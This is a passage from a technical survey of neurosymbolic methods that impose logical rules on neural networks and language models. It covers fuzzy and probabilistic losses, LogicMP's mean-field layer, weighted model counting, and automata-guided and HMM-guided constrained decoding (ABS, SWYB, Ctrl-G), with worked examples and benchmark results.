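| DeepProbLog | 97.20 | 92.18 | 95.16 | 87.21 |

The rule helped most when examples were scarce. Training got stuck in about one run in five, so the researchers averaged the best ten of 15 runs for the first two methods. They took DeepProbLog's figures from its own paper, so its small deficit is weak evidence that it performs worse.

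Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) tested fuzzy arithmetic on harder formulas in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*. They compared the direction in which various approximations push a network's outputs with the direction that increases the exact probability of satisfying the formula. A score of 1 means the directions match, and 0 means they are unrelated. The product version of "and", which Logic Tensor Networks use, scored 0.92 on the ROAD-R traffic requirements but only 0.54 to 0.64 on three sets of competition formulas. A version that uses the minimum instead scored 0.09 to 0.19, because it adjusts only one output at a time.

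Maene and colleagues then used the fast approximations to optimize 33 of the easier formulas, which exact solvers handle without difficulty. None of the methods succeeded consistently. Good results on digit addition therefore do not show that a fuzzy loss can teach a network a complex set of rules.

### Approximate probabilities: LogicMP

A layer that stays in place after training can correct new outputs. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LogicMP*, built such a layer for first-order rules. It relies on a Markov logic network, a probability model in which each rule has a weight. The probability of an assignment is proportional to

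exp(total of the neural network's scores + Σ weight of rule × number of its instances that hold)

If a rule has a weight of 2, breaking one more instance of it makes an assignment e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely, other things being equal, but not impossible.

One task was to group the words on a scanned form into blocks. The network predicts for each pair of words whether they belong together, written C(a, b), and the rule is transitivity:

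∀a ∀b ∀c (C(a, b) ∧ C(b, c) → C(a, c))

A document of 512 words has about 262,000 pairs and 134 million instances of the rule. Computing exact probabilities is infeasible, so LogicMP uses a mean-field approximation. It treats the pairs as independent, gives each one a probability, and repeatedly adjusts every probability based on the others.

Suppose the network gives C(a, b) and C(b, c) probabilities of 0.9 and C(a, c) a probability of 0.3. Consider only the instance above, with a weight of 2. It affects C(a, c) only when both of its conditions hold, which has probability 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 if they are independent. The layer therefore multiplies the odds of C(a, c) by e to the power 2 · 0.81:

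(0.3 / 0.7) · e^1.62 ≈ 2.17

This corresponds to a probability of 0.68. At the same time, the doubt about C(a, c) lowers the probabilities of the other two pairs. If b and c belong together but a and c do not, then a and b cannot belong together. The odds of C(a, b) fall from 9 to 9 · e^(−2 · 0.9 · 0.7) ≈ 2.55, a probability of 0.72, and C(b, c) changes in the same way. The layer repeats the step with the new probabilities until they settle at about 0.83 for C(a, b) and C(b, c) and 0.63 for C(a, c). All three pairs are then predicted to belong together, as the rule requires.

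With a weight of 1, the probabilities settle at about 0.85, 0.85 and 0.47. If a program accepts every pair above 0.5, the output now breaks the rule. A larger weight would fix this case, but the method can't guarantee that the output always follows the rule, because the weights are finite, the layer stops after a fixed number of steps, and the program decides on each pair separately.

LogicMP is fast because it processes the instances together. For each pair (a, c), it sums over b the probability of C(a, b) times that of C(b, c). Computing these sums for all pairs is a matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly. The layer handled all 262,000 pairs in 0.03 seconds, while the circuits behind the semantic loss and the Semantic Probabilistic Layer could not be built for more than eight words.

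On the form dataset, the layer raised the overall F1 score from 82.0 to 83.3 and the score for blocks of more than 20 words from 46.7 to 50.1. A training penalty on each instance left the overall score at 82.0 and raised the score for long blocks to 47.8. F1 measures agreement with the correct blocks, so it does not measure how often the output still broke transitivity.

Xu and colleagues also tested LogicMP on two datasets, one about a university department and the other about duplicate entries in citations, where the task was to predict relations from a few known facts. Compared with an earlier method that trained the same network on the same rules, LogicMP raised the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) from 0.11 to 0.30 on the first dataset and from 0.64 to 0.82 on the second. LogicMP was about ten times faster, so the researchers could train on 20 million instances instead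 of 16,000, and they attribute the improvement to this.

Soft rules help when the rules have exceptions. For a task of finding names in text, Xu and colleagues added the rule that names in the same list are of the same type, such as sports clubs. This is usually, but not always, true. On texts with lists, F1 rose from 94.68 to 97.41.

Ordinary code can guarantee transitivity by putting all words connected by a chain of accepted pairs into one block. But a single wrong pair would then merge two blocks, whereas LogicMP can weigh that pair against all the others.

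### What exact inference would need

Like the Semantic Probabilistic Layer, any system that rules out violations while keeping the network's probabilities needs the weighted model count, the total probability of all valid assignments. Computing it is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of any propositional formula. Maene and colleagues note that even approximating it within a guaranteed error bound is NP-hard.

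First-order rules sometimes have a structure that makes counting easy. With n people, the smoking rule involves n propositions about smoking and n² about friendship. For three people this gives 12 propositions and 4,096 assignments. Instead of checking them all, we can choose the number of smokers, k. The rule then forbids exactly the k(n − k) friendships from a smoker to a non-smoker, and every other friendship is free. The number of valid assignments is therefore

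Σₖ (number of ways to choose k smokers) · 2^(n² − k(n − k))

For three people, the sum is 512 + 384 + 384 + 512 = 1,792. If every proposition has a probability of one half, the weighted model count is 1,792 / 4,096 = 0.4375. For 20 people there are about 10¹²⁶ assignments, but the sum has only 21 terms.

The shortcut works because the people are interchangeable, so only the number of smokers matters. A similar method exists for every first-order formula with at most two variables, including those with "there exists". For a fixed formula, the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of objects. Some formulas with three variables are computationally hard even when all objects are interchangeable. In 2023, Wang and co-authors extended the two-variable result from counting to sampling, so a program can efficiently draw random assignments that always satisfy the formula. Such sampling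 would enforce the formula as a hard constraint over a finite set of objects.

A neural network removes the symmetry that these methods need. It gives Ann and Ben different probabilities of smoking and each pair its own friendship probability, so knowing only how many people smoke is no longer enough. If the friendships form an arbitrary fixed network, even counting the possible groups of smokers is #P-complete. Xu and colleagues cite this need for symmetric inputs as a reason such methods cannot simply be added to neural networks. They also note that counting is #P-complete for transitivity, the rule in their form task.

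### The dispute over independence

Like the semantic loss, many probabilistic systems avoid part of this difficulty by treating the propositions as independent given the input. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that this assumption makes networks overconfident.

The paper's example is a traffic light that cannot be red and green at once. If the network gives red a probability r and green a probability g, and treats them as independent, the probability of both is rg. The semantic loss is lowest when rg = 0, so the network must become certain that one of the lights is off, even if the image does not reveal which. The network cannot express "either red or green, with equal probability", because r = g = 0.5 gives a 25% chance of both. The paper proves more generally that an independent distribution minimizes the loss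 only if it is certain about enough propositions to make the formula true whatever the others are.

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blame the loss instead. They represented the two lights with images of handwritten digits, 1 for on and 0 for off. The training labels indicated only whether a pair obeyed the rule. When the 3,200 training examples included pairs with both lights on, labelled as violations, independent networks learned to recognize all four combinations. Without those negative examples, the networks always predicted that both lights were off, even when both were on. The researchers add that the semantic loss usually supplements ordinary labelled data, and that a programming language such as DeepProbLog can build dependent concepts from independent choices.

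Their experiment shows that negative examples can prevent the collapse, but it does not test the point about uncertainty. Each digit image made clear whether its light was on, so no input was ambiguous between red and green. Negative examples are also unavailable when a rule always holds. If no real traffic light shows red and green together, no photograph can show a violation.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) reply in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* with a proof that models that assume independence can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts. Such a model's probabilities therefore cannot reflect the possibility that it has learned the wrong meanings for its concepts while still giving correct final answers. Marra and colleagues accept these results for such models but call the assumption "a modelling choice". Markov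 logic networks, for example, let propositions depend on one another directly, although LogicMP's mean-field step reintroduces independence as an approximation.

The Semantic Probabilistic Layer can represent the undecided case exactly by assigning a probability of one half to "only red", one half to "only green", and zero to "both". It can do this only for rules whose circuits are small enough to build.

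## Temporal logic enforced during text generation: automata-guided beam search

For rules about the order of events, a DFA can serve a similar purpose to the circuit in the Semantic Probabilistic Layer. As a language model generates text, a program tracks the automaton's state and blocks any token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy. Collura and colleagues published such a method as TRIDENT in June 2025 and renamed it ABS (automata-guided beam search) in a November 2025 revision. ABS works without retraining on any model that assigns probabilities to the next element of a sequence. It accepts any rule that a program can translate into a DFA, including every LTLf formula.

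### Counting the tokens still needed

In the example about the cat and the politician, both words must appear before the end marker. One way to write this in LTLf is

(¬end U cat) ∧ (¬end U politician) ∧ F end

Before generation starts, existing software translates the formula into a DFA. A shortest-path algorithm then computes each state's distance to acceptance, the smallest number of tokens needed to get from that state to an accepting one. As before, "politician" takes three tokens (here "pol", "itic" and "ian"), and "cat" and the end marker take one each. This gives the following states and distances:

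| State | Distance | After "cat" | After "politician" | After the end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word (start) | 5 | Cat only | Politician only | Dead |
| Cat only | 4 | stay | Both words | Dead |
| Politician only | 2 | Both words | stay | Dead |
| Both words | 1 | stay | stay | Accepted |
| Accepted | 0 | – | – | – |
| Dead | infinite | – | – | – |

Other words leave the state unchanged. The full automaton also has states for a half-written "politician". For example, if the text contains "cat" and ends in "pol", the distance is 3, because the word needs two more tokens and the end marker is one more.

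For each candidate token, the program compares the distance of the resulting state with the number of tokens that would remain. It drops the candidate if the distance is larger. An early end marker leads to the Dead state, whose distance is infinite, so the same comparison also blocks tokens that break the rule outright. With a limit of eight tokens, one possible text develops like this:

| Token written | Tokens left | State | Distance |
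|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | Neither word | 5 |
| The | 7 | Neither word | 5 |
| cat | 6 | Cat only | 4 |
| saw | 5 | Cat only | 4 |
| a | 4 | Cat only | 4 |
| pol | 3 | Cat only, "politician" begun | 3 |
| itic | 2 | Cat only, "politician" begun | 2 |
| ian | 1 | Both words | 1 |
| end marker | 0 | Accepted | 0 |

At the start, the model has three tokens to spare, and it uses them on "The", "saw" and "a". After that, every token must bring the text closer to acceptance. If a candidate placed "sleepy" before "politician", only three tokens would remain to cover a distance of 4, so the program would drop it.

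### Choosing among the texts that pass

Beam search keeps several partial texts, called beams. At each step it extends all of them and keeps the highest-scoring extensions. ABS applies the distance check to every extension before this selection.

The check alone can produce poor text because it takes effect late. Suppose a beam contains "The old dog", five tokens remain, and the distance is 5. The next token must then be "cat" or "pol". The program could end up with "The old dog cat politician", which satisfies the formula but makes no sense.

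ABS therefore also raises the scores of tokens that make progress toward acceptance. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, give a formula for this step in SWYB, a later system based on the same idea. If K tokens remain before the choice and a candidate would leave a distance of D, the program computes

α = α_min + (1 − α_min) · min(1, D / (K − 1))

It then moves the candidate's score a fraction α of the way toward the best score among the allowed tokens. For example, if "cat" is the second token in the trace, K = 7, D = 4, and the designer sets α_min to 0.25, then α is 0.75. If "cat" had a score of 6 and the best allowed token had a score of 10, the score for "cat" would rise to 9. With only five tokens left, α would be 1 and "cat" would tie for the best score. Because the pressure to include the word builds gradually, the model has a better chance of fitting it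 into a sensible sentence.

### Why every returned text complies

The proof relies on the invariant that after t tokens, every beam has a distance of at most T − t, where T is the maximum length.

1. At the start, t is 0, so the property holds if the distance of the start state is at most T. Otherwise no valid text fits within the limit.
2. Suppose the property holds after t tokens. The program keeps only extensions with a distance of at most T − t − 1, so it also holds after t + 1 tokens.
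3. The program never runs out of extensions. If a beam has a distance d greater than 0, the first token of its shortest completion leads to a distance of d − 1, which passes the check. If a text is already complete, the program carries it forward unchanged.
4. After T tokens, the distance of every beam is at most 0, so every beam is in an accepting state.

This argument doesn't depend on the language model, so the guarantee would hold even for an untrained one. But the third step requires the program to consider the token that continues the shortest completion. If the program examined only the model's 50 most probable tokens, "pol" might not be among them when it is the only token allowed. To prevent this, SWYB adds tokens supplied by the automaton to the model's top choices.

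The proof also assumes that the DFA fits in memory and that the program maps tokens to words correctly. An error in the formula or the mapping can produce a text that passes every check but breaks the intended rule.

### Labelling outfits in order

The simplest test of ABS uses Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small images of ten kinds of clothing, instead of text. Collura and colleagues arranged its test images into sequences that obey 13 groups of rules about which items can go together and in what order someone can put them on. For example, G(Sandal → ¬F Trouser) forbids putting on trousers after sandals, and F(Trouser ∨ Dress) requires trousers or a dress at some point.

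An ordinary image classifier labelled 91.03% of the images correctly but got every label right in only 64.09% of the sequences. With ABS and ten beams, these figures rose to 95.58% and 80.66%. The rules can correct a label. Suppose the first image is clearly a T-shirt and the classifier gives the second a probability of 0.50 for "shirt" and 0.45 for "coat". The rules forbid a shirt after a T-shirt but allow a coat, so ABS chooses "coat".

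The researchers built every test sequence to obey the rules, so any labelling that breaks them must contain an error. If some real outfits broke the rules, ABS would get those wrong even when the classifier had labelled every item correctly.

### Finding the likeliest valid sequence

Beam search can discard the beginning of the best valid sequence if that beginning scores badly. For the outfits, a program could avoid this with dynamic programming, keeping the highest-scoring sequence for each automaton state at each image. Two sequences in the same state allow the same continuations, and the classifier's scores for later images do not depend on earlier labels, so the lower-scoring sequence can never end with a higher score than the other.

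This shortcut fails for language models because the probability of the next token can depend on all the text so far. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that finding the most likely sequence is NP-hard for autoregressive models, even if the only constraint is that the end marker must be at a given position. For a propositional formula with m variables, they construct a model that generates m random bits, one for each variable. The model can generate the end marker next only if those bits satisfy the formula. A program that always found the most likely sequence with the end marker right after the bits could therefore determine whether any propositional formula is satisfiable.

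The June 2025 version of the ABS paper states that the problem is NP-hard even for a Markov chain, where each element depends only on the one before it, with a single element fixed in advance. That cannot be right unless P = NP, because dynamic programming solves this case in polynomial time by keeping the best sequence for each possible last element. The mistake does not affect the proof that ABS returns valid sequences, and Pachet and Roy's result still justifies an approximate search for language models.

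### When tokens cut across words

The formula about the cat and the politician refers to words, but the model generates tokens, so the automaton in the trace above needs states for a half-written "politician". Without them, the state after "pol" would still be Cat only, with a distance of 4 and three tokens left, and the program would reject "pol", the only token that leads to a valid text.

Word endings cause a different problem. If the model writes "cat" and then "alog", the text contains the word "catalog", not "cat". A program that counted the word as soon as the token "cat" appeared could accept a text that breaks a rule requiring "cat". The program has to wait until the next token shows that the word has ended.

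The 2024 Google paper *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* describes tokenization as "both ambiguous and misaligned with the formal grammar". It is ambiguous because different token sequences can spell the same word. A model could write "politician" with the three tokens above or as ten single letters. If a rule forbids the word but the automaton recognizes only the three-token version, the model can break the rule by spelling the word out. Tokenization is misaligned because a token may not match a single unit of the grammar. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, one token may contain both the quotation mark that ends a string and the brace that closes the object.

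One solution is to define the automaton over characters. The program runs a token's characters through the automaton one by one to find the state that the token leads to. Every way of splitting "politician" into tokens then leads to the same state, and a token that contains several symbols moves the automaton several steps. The Google paper derives an efficient solution for all regular languages, which are the languages that DFAs can recognize. The calculation needs only the language model's scores for the next token and does not depend on the model's size.

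The designer still has to decide what counts as an occurrence of a word. If "drove" should count as "drive", the automaton has to include both forms.

### Sentences that must include given words

CommonGen is a benchmark in which a model receives a few concepts, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and must write a sentence that includes them all. Collura and colleagues compared ABS with Ctrl-G, which steers a language model by estimating the probability that its text will satisfy the rule. Both methods used GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, without fine-tuning. The June 2025 version of the ABS paper gives these results, with coverage as the percentage of constraint satisfaction:

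| Method | Coverage | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-G | 100 | 45.2 | 32.1 | 16.0 | 30.8 |
| ABS | 100 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 15.7 | 29.3 |

The last four columns measure similarity to sentences written by people. ROUGE-L measures how many words appear in the same order, and BLEU-4 counts shared phrases of up to four words. CIDEr also counts shared phrases but gives rarer ones more weight, and SPICE compares the objects and relations that the sentences describe.

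ABS has a far higher BLEU-4 score but slightly lower CIDEr and SPICE scores. With a fine-tuned GPT-2, the pattern was the same against GeLaTo, the predecessor of Ctrl-G: BLEU-4 was 49.5 against 34.0, but CIDEr was 16.2 against 17.2 and SPICE 29.7 against 32.2. It is odd for BLEU-4 to rise by about 15 points while CIDEr falls, since both count shared phrases. The researchers took the competitors' scores from earlier papers, so differences in how BLEU-4 was computed may explain part of the gap. The scores are therefore weak evidence that ABS writes better sentences.

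The difference in speed is clearer. With a limit of 32 tokens, ABS was 4.7 times as fast as Ctrl-G when both used four beams, 1.8 times with 64 and 1.3 times with 128. The quality scores above are for ABS with 64 beams.

For a harder test, the researchers also required the words to appear in a given order. If "frisbee" must come before "catch", part of the formula is

(¬(catch ∨ dot) U frisbee) ∧ F catch

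which means that neither "catch" nor a full stop may appear before "frisbee", and that "catch" must appear at some point. Another part, G(dot → X end), requires the text to end immediately after the first full stop, so the model cannot spread the words over several sentences. Collura and colleagues used ABS with a version of Llama that has 8 billion parameters and compared it with four OpenAI models that received the same task as a prompt.

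| Model | Released | Coverage | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 64.5 | 42.2 | 24.9 | 13.5 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 83.3 | 42.2 | 23.7 | 12.4 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 73.9 | 42.7 | 25.2 | 13.4 | 42.2 |
| o1 | 2024 | 99.8 | 43.1 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 41.3 |
| Llama 8B with ABS | 2024 | 100 | 40.0 | 25.6 | 13.6 | 41.7 |

A small model with ABS thus followed the order more reliably than much larger models and wrote sentences of similar measured quality. But o1, which reasons before it answers, missed the target in only 0.2% of cases without any automaton. All of these models are at least two years old, so the table does not show how often current ones would fail. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) built a separate benchmark, also called Ordered CommonGen, and tested 36 models on it, so scores under this name may not be comparable.

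A simpler method is to generate a sentence, check whether it contains the given words in order, which a program can do easily, and try again if it fails. But failures tend to recur on the same inputs, so retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent. With independent attempts, GPT-4o's 26.1% failure rate would fall to about 0.002% after eight tries. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) tested models that translate sentences into graphs of their meaning. With 600 training examples, eight attempts still left 10.2% of inputs without a valid graph. The paper concludes that constraints belong in the generation step itself.

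### Running out of tokens

Many systems that enforce constraints ignore the length limit. They block a token only if no continuation of any length could make the text valid. A model writing JSON can therefore keep opening braces until it reaches the limit. Each brace is allowed when the model writes it, but the final text is invalid because braces are still open.

In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) write that, as far as they know, both popular open-source tools and commercial services such as the OpenAI API work this way. They tested the effect on 1,000 requests that a model had to answer with a function call, written in either JSON or a Python-like format. They compared two methods that differ only in whether the check takes account of the tokens left. Both methods sampled four texts in parallel for each request.

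| Check | Valid JSON calls | Valid Python-like calls | Time per token, relative to no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some completion exists | 95.26% | 98.12% | 1.08 |
| Some completion fits in the tokens left | 100% | 100% | 1.10 |

The method without a length check barely improved when it sampled 16 texts instead of four, and still produced only 95.40% valid JSON. The stricter check added almost no running time. For each automaton state and number of remaining tokens, Dang and colleagues store whether the model can still reach an accepting state. They compute this table once by working backward from the end, and a GPU can then check the entire vocabulary at once.

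The check interferes only when few tokens remain, so it doesn't affect most of the text. In the example with the cat and the politician, every state except Dead has a distance of at most 5, so a token that makes no progress fails the length check only once five or fewer tokens remain. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) found that a check of this kind is inactive until the last 17 to 38 tokens on its JSON formats. The paper also proves that the check is as permissive as possible, because allowing any token it rejects would cause some language model to produce an invalid output. When no valid output fits within the limit, the program can report this before it starts.

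A simpler safeguard is to reserve a fixed number of tokens for finishing the output. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* compared the options on its meaning graphs under a tight token limit. Some graphs remained incomplete without a length check, and a fixed reserve cut off content. A decoder that tracked the remaining distance completed every graph. Revising earlier tokens produced graphs of similar quality, but that is impossible once a user or another program has received them.

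### Nested structures

A DFA cannot check brackets nested to arbitrary depth, because it would need a different state for every possible number of open brackets. LTLf has the same limitation. Grammars for JSON, SQL and programming languages allow such nesting. The standard machine for these grammars is a pushdown automaton, which also has a stack. It records each open bracket on the stack and removes it when the bracket closes.

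The stack can grow without limit, so a program cannot list the distance for every configuration. SWYB computes distances only for stacks up to a chosen height, which limits the depth of nesting. The soundness proof is otherwise much the same as for ABS. If the computed distances show that a completion fits within the length limit, SWYB returns a valid text. Otherwise, it reports that it cannot guarantee one, although there might be a valid text that needs a taller stack.

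Collura and colleagues tested SWYB on 100 JSON tasks with a limit of 120 tokens, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each task has a schema that specifies the fields and their data types. SWYB satisfied the schema every time with all three models, whereas five other constraint tools did so in 77% to 90% of cases. When the limit was raised to 4,096 tokens, the other tools could reach 100% valid JSON, but they satisfied the schema little or no more often. The researchers attribute this to models that keep opening new structures with no signal to start closing them.

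In another experiment, the models translated English instructions for drones into temporal-logic formulas. With SWYB, every formula had correct syntax, but with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, only 29.6% had the right meaning, compared with 22.1% without constraints. If an engineer used this model to write the rules for ABS, ABS would therefore usually guarantee that the output followed the wrong rule.

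SWYB's preparation time varies widely with the grammar. It took 0.42 seconds for temporal-logic formulas with up to 50 nested parentheses and an average of 0.29 seconds for a JSON schema, but 3 hours and 40 minutes for SQL with up to three nested queries. SWYB can reuse the result for every later request with the same grammar.

### How large the automata become

A DFA grows doubly exponentially only in the worst case. Its size in practice depends on how much it has to track. If a text must contain five words in any order, the DFA has to record which of them have appeared, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. For 20 words there are about a million. If the order is fixed, the DFA only has to count how many words have appeared, which gives 21 possibilities for 20 words. The ordered version of CommonGen therefore needs a smaller automaton, even though it is harder for a language model.

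Dang and colleagues give the example of a function with inputs x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ, where a valid call must include both xᵢ and yᵢ for at least one i. If the x inputs come first, a DFA's states must record which of them the call contained until it reaches the y inputs, which takes at least 2ⁿ states. A nondeterministic automaton can treat each pair as a separate possibility, so its size grows only in proportion to n.

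A program can use such an automaton directly by tracking every state the automaton could be in after the text so far. A new token passes the length check if at least one of the resulting states can reach acceptance before the length limit. Each set of states corresponds to one state of the DFA, so the guarantee is the same, but the program only has to handle the sets that come up during generation.

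The difference matters for real grammars. For the SQL grammar in their experiments, Dang and colleagues obtained these sizes:

| Automaton reads | Nondeterministic automaton | DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 7,999 states | 57,263 states |
| Tokens | 31,858 states | ran out of memory |

ABS, as Collura and colleagues describe it, requires a DFA, so it could not have used the token-level version of this grammar on the same machine.

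Many everyday rules need much smaller automata, and a program can build them on demand. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) generates action plans and builds new automata for every task. The two stages of construction took a median of 2.3 and 0.7 seconds. The constraints then did not slow generation, which took 20.6 milliseconds per token with them and 20.9 without.

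## Steering a language model by the probability of future compliance: Ctrl-G

ABS guarantees that every text satisfies its rule, but blocking tokens changes how often each compliant text appears. Suppose a model starts a text with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and the finished text complies with the rule 1% of the time after A and 100% of the time after B.

Masking sets the probability of forbidden next tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Both A and B can still lead to a compliant text, so masking doesn't change their probabilities, and 90% of the texts start with A. Those texts must then follow one of the rare compliant continuations of A.

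Conditioning means sampling from the model's own distribution restricted to compliant texts. This is equivalent to generating texts freely and discarding those that break the rule. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 freely generated texts start with A, and 9 of these comply. The other 100 start with B, and all of them comply. Then only 9 of the 109 compliant texts, about 8%, start with A.

Masking and conditioning can give different distributions even when a model assigns every sequence the same probability. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a model generates three random bits, and the rule requires exactly one 1. Conditioning gives 001, 010 and 100 a probability of one third each. With masking, the first bit is 1 half of the time, and the remaining bits must then be 0, so 100 has a probability of one half, while 001 and 010 have one quarter each.

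### The exact rule for the next token

Let α be the event that the finished text complies. By Bayes' rule, conditioning chooses the next token with probability

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, α) = p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · p(α | x₁, …, xₜ) / p(α | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so a program can multiply the first two factors and rescale. In the example, before rescaling, A gets 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.009 and B gets 0.1 · 1 = 0.1. Masking amounts to replacing the second factor with 1 whenever it is above zero.

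A language model supplies the first factor directly. The second factor, the probability of future compliance, is the total probability of all compliant ways to finish the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens left, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations. Dynamic programming fails here because each token can depend on all the earlier ones, which is also why it fails in the search for the most likely text.

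The sum can be hard to compute, as Pachet and Roy's model shows. The model generates random bits and can end the text after them only if they satisfy a propositional formula. If it always ends the text whenever they do, the probability that the end marker comes right after the bits equals the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing this probability is as hard as model counting.

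Rejection sampling, which discards texts that violate the constraint and tries again, avoids the sum and samples from exactly the right distribution. It takes about nine attempts on average in the example with A and B, and would take about a million if one text in a million complied.

### A hidden Markov model as a stand-in

Ctrl-G, which Zhang, Kung and colleagues introduced in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024), takes the second factor, the probability of future compliance, from a simpler model called a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM has a finite number of hidden states. At each step it moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and then produces a token with probabilities that depend only on the new state. The current hidden state therefore contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

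The researchers distill the language model into an HMM by sampling texts from the model and training the HMM to produce similar ones. They do this once, and the same HMM then works for any rule that can be expressed as a DFA. The language model does not change.

For each position t, hidden state z and DFA state s, the program computes Cₜ(z, s), the HMM's probability that the finished text of n tokens ends in an accepting state. At the end, Cₙ(z, s) is 1 if s is accepting and 0 if not. The program then works backward:

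Cₜ(z, s) = Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) · Σₓ p(x | z′) · Cₜ₊₁(z′, δ(s, x))

Here z′ is the next hidden state, x is the next token, and δ(s, x) is the DFA state after reading x.

An example HMM has two hidden states, "animals" and "politics", and stays in its current state with probability 0.9. It produces the word "cat" with probability 0.2 in "animals" and never in "politics". The rule is that the text must contain "cat", which has not appeared yet.

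| Tokens left | From "animals" | From "politics" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.9 · (0.2 + 0.8 · 0.18) + 0.1 · 0.02 ≈ 0.31 | 0.1 · (0.2 + 0.8 · 0.18) + 0.9 · 0.02 ≈ 0.05 |

Ctrl-G multiplies these estimates into the language model's probabilities:

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, α) ∝ p_LM(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · p_HMM(α | x₁, …, xₜ)

Suppose the language model gives "senator" a probability of 0.4 and "dog" 0.2, and two more tokens will follow. If "senator" always indicates the hidden state "politics" and "dog" always indicates "animals", multiplying each word's probability by its estimated probability of future compliance gives about 0.02 for "senator" and 0.06 for "dog". "Dog" is now three times as likely as "senator", whereas masking would have left it half as likely. When a text is compatible with several hidden states, the program averages their estimates, weighted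 by each state's probability.

The running time for a text of n tokens is proportional to n · m · h², where m is the number of edges in the DFA and h is the number of hidden states. With 32,768 hidden states, h² is about 1.07 billion, but a GPU can do much of the work in parallel. GeLaTo, Ctrl-G's predecessor, used the same idea but only for rules requiring keywords. With five keywords and 4,096 hidden states, it took 143 seconds per example, compared with 4.6 seconds for Ctrl-G.

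### Approximate probabilities, guaranteed compliance

The HMM is a crude imitation of a language model, so its estimates can be far off. Compliance does not depend on their accuracy, for three reasons:

1. If no compliant completion fits into the remaining tokens, the estimate is exactly zero, because the DFA cannot reach an accepting state. The program never chooses such a token.
2. If the estimate for the current text is above zero, it is also above zero for at least one next token, because it is an average over next tokens. The language model gives every token some probability, so the program always has a choice.
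3. After the last token, the estimate is 1 for a compliant text and 0 for any other.

The HMM must also give at least one compliant text a positive probability at the start, and rounding must not turn a tiny estimate into zero. Under these conditions, errors in the HMM change how often each compliant text appears but never allow a noncompliant one.

Replacing every positive estimate with 1 would turn Ctrl-G into masking with a length check. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference by requiring a sentence to end with "in the park". Guidance, a masking tool, wrote a garbled phrase about something "heavily secured" and appended the required words, while Ctrl-G wrote that a man and a woman were walking in the park.

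### Inserting text into stories

The main experiment in the Ctrl-G paper used 800 passages from stories that people had written together with GPT-3.5. A model had to continue the story in half the cases and fill a gap in the middle in the other half. In some cases its text had to include one to three given phrases, in some it had to stay within a given word count range, some had both requirements, and some had neither.

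The researchers combined TULU2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with an HMM of about 2 billion parameters trained on 5 million sampled texts. When filling a gap, TULU2 received only the text before it. The text after the gap was part of the constraint, so only the HMM steered the insertion toward it. For every system, the researchers generated 128 candidates and kept the most probable one. Three people rated each result from 1 to 5 without knowing the rules.

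The table shows the results when both kinds of rule applied. "Good and compliant" means the text obeyed the rules and had an average rating above 3.

| System | Continuing: rating | Compliant | Good and compliant | Filling a gap: rating | Compliant | Good and compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2 | 3.88 | 1% | 1% | 2.74 | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.36 | 31% | 31% | 2.31 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 4.26 | 59% | 57% | 3.10 | 27% | 14% |
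| Ctrl-G | 3.96 | 100% | 90% | 3.59 | 100% | 82% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations, but Ctrl-G filled gaps better and more reliably. Without any rules, their ratings for filling gaps were nearly equal, at 3.77 for Ctrl-G and 3.79 for GPT-4.

The comparison overstates Ctrl-G's advantage in compliance. A short program can count words and search for phrases, so the researchers could have kept the most probable compliant text among GPT-4's 128 candidates instead of the most probable text overall. The models are also several years old, so the figures provide little evidence about current ones.

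Zhang and colleagues also tried Ctrl-G on 293 school math problems in which TULU2 had failed to use all the given numbers. Requiring every number to appear in the reasoning raised accuracy by 3.4%, to 28.3%, so a rule about wording can help a little with reasoning.

### Rules whose DFA is too large

When a rule needs a huge DFA, Ctrl-G runs out of time or memory. A smaller nondeterministic automaton would avoid this, but one text may have several accepting paths through it, so a sum over paths would count that text several times. Counting each text once is #P-complete, even if every text of a given length is equally likely.

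In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, Sun and Meel (2026) therefore estimate the probability from random samples. Their system, NFA-LM, assigns each sampled text to a single path, so it counts the text only once. The user chooses an error ε and the probability that the estimates for all prefixes of a given text are within a factor of 1 ± ε of the HMM's exact values. The running time is polynomial in the size of the automaton.

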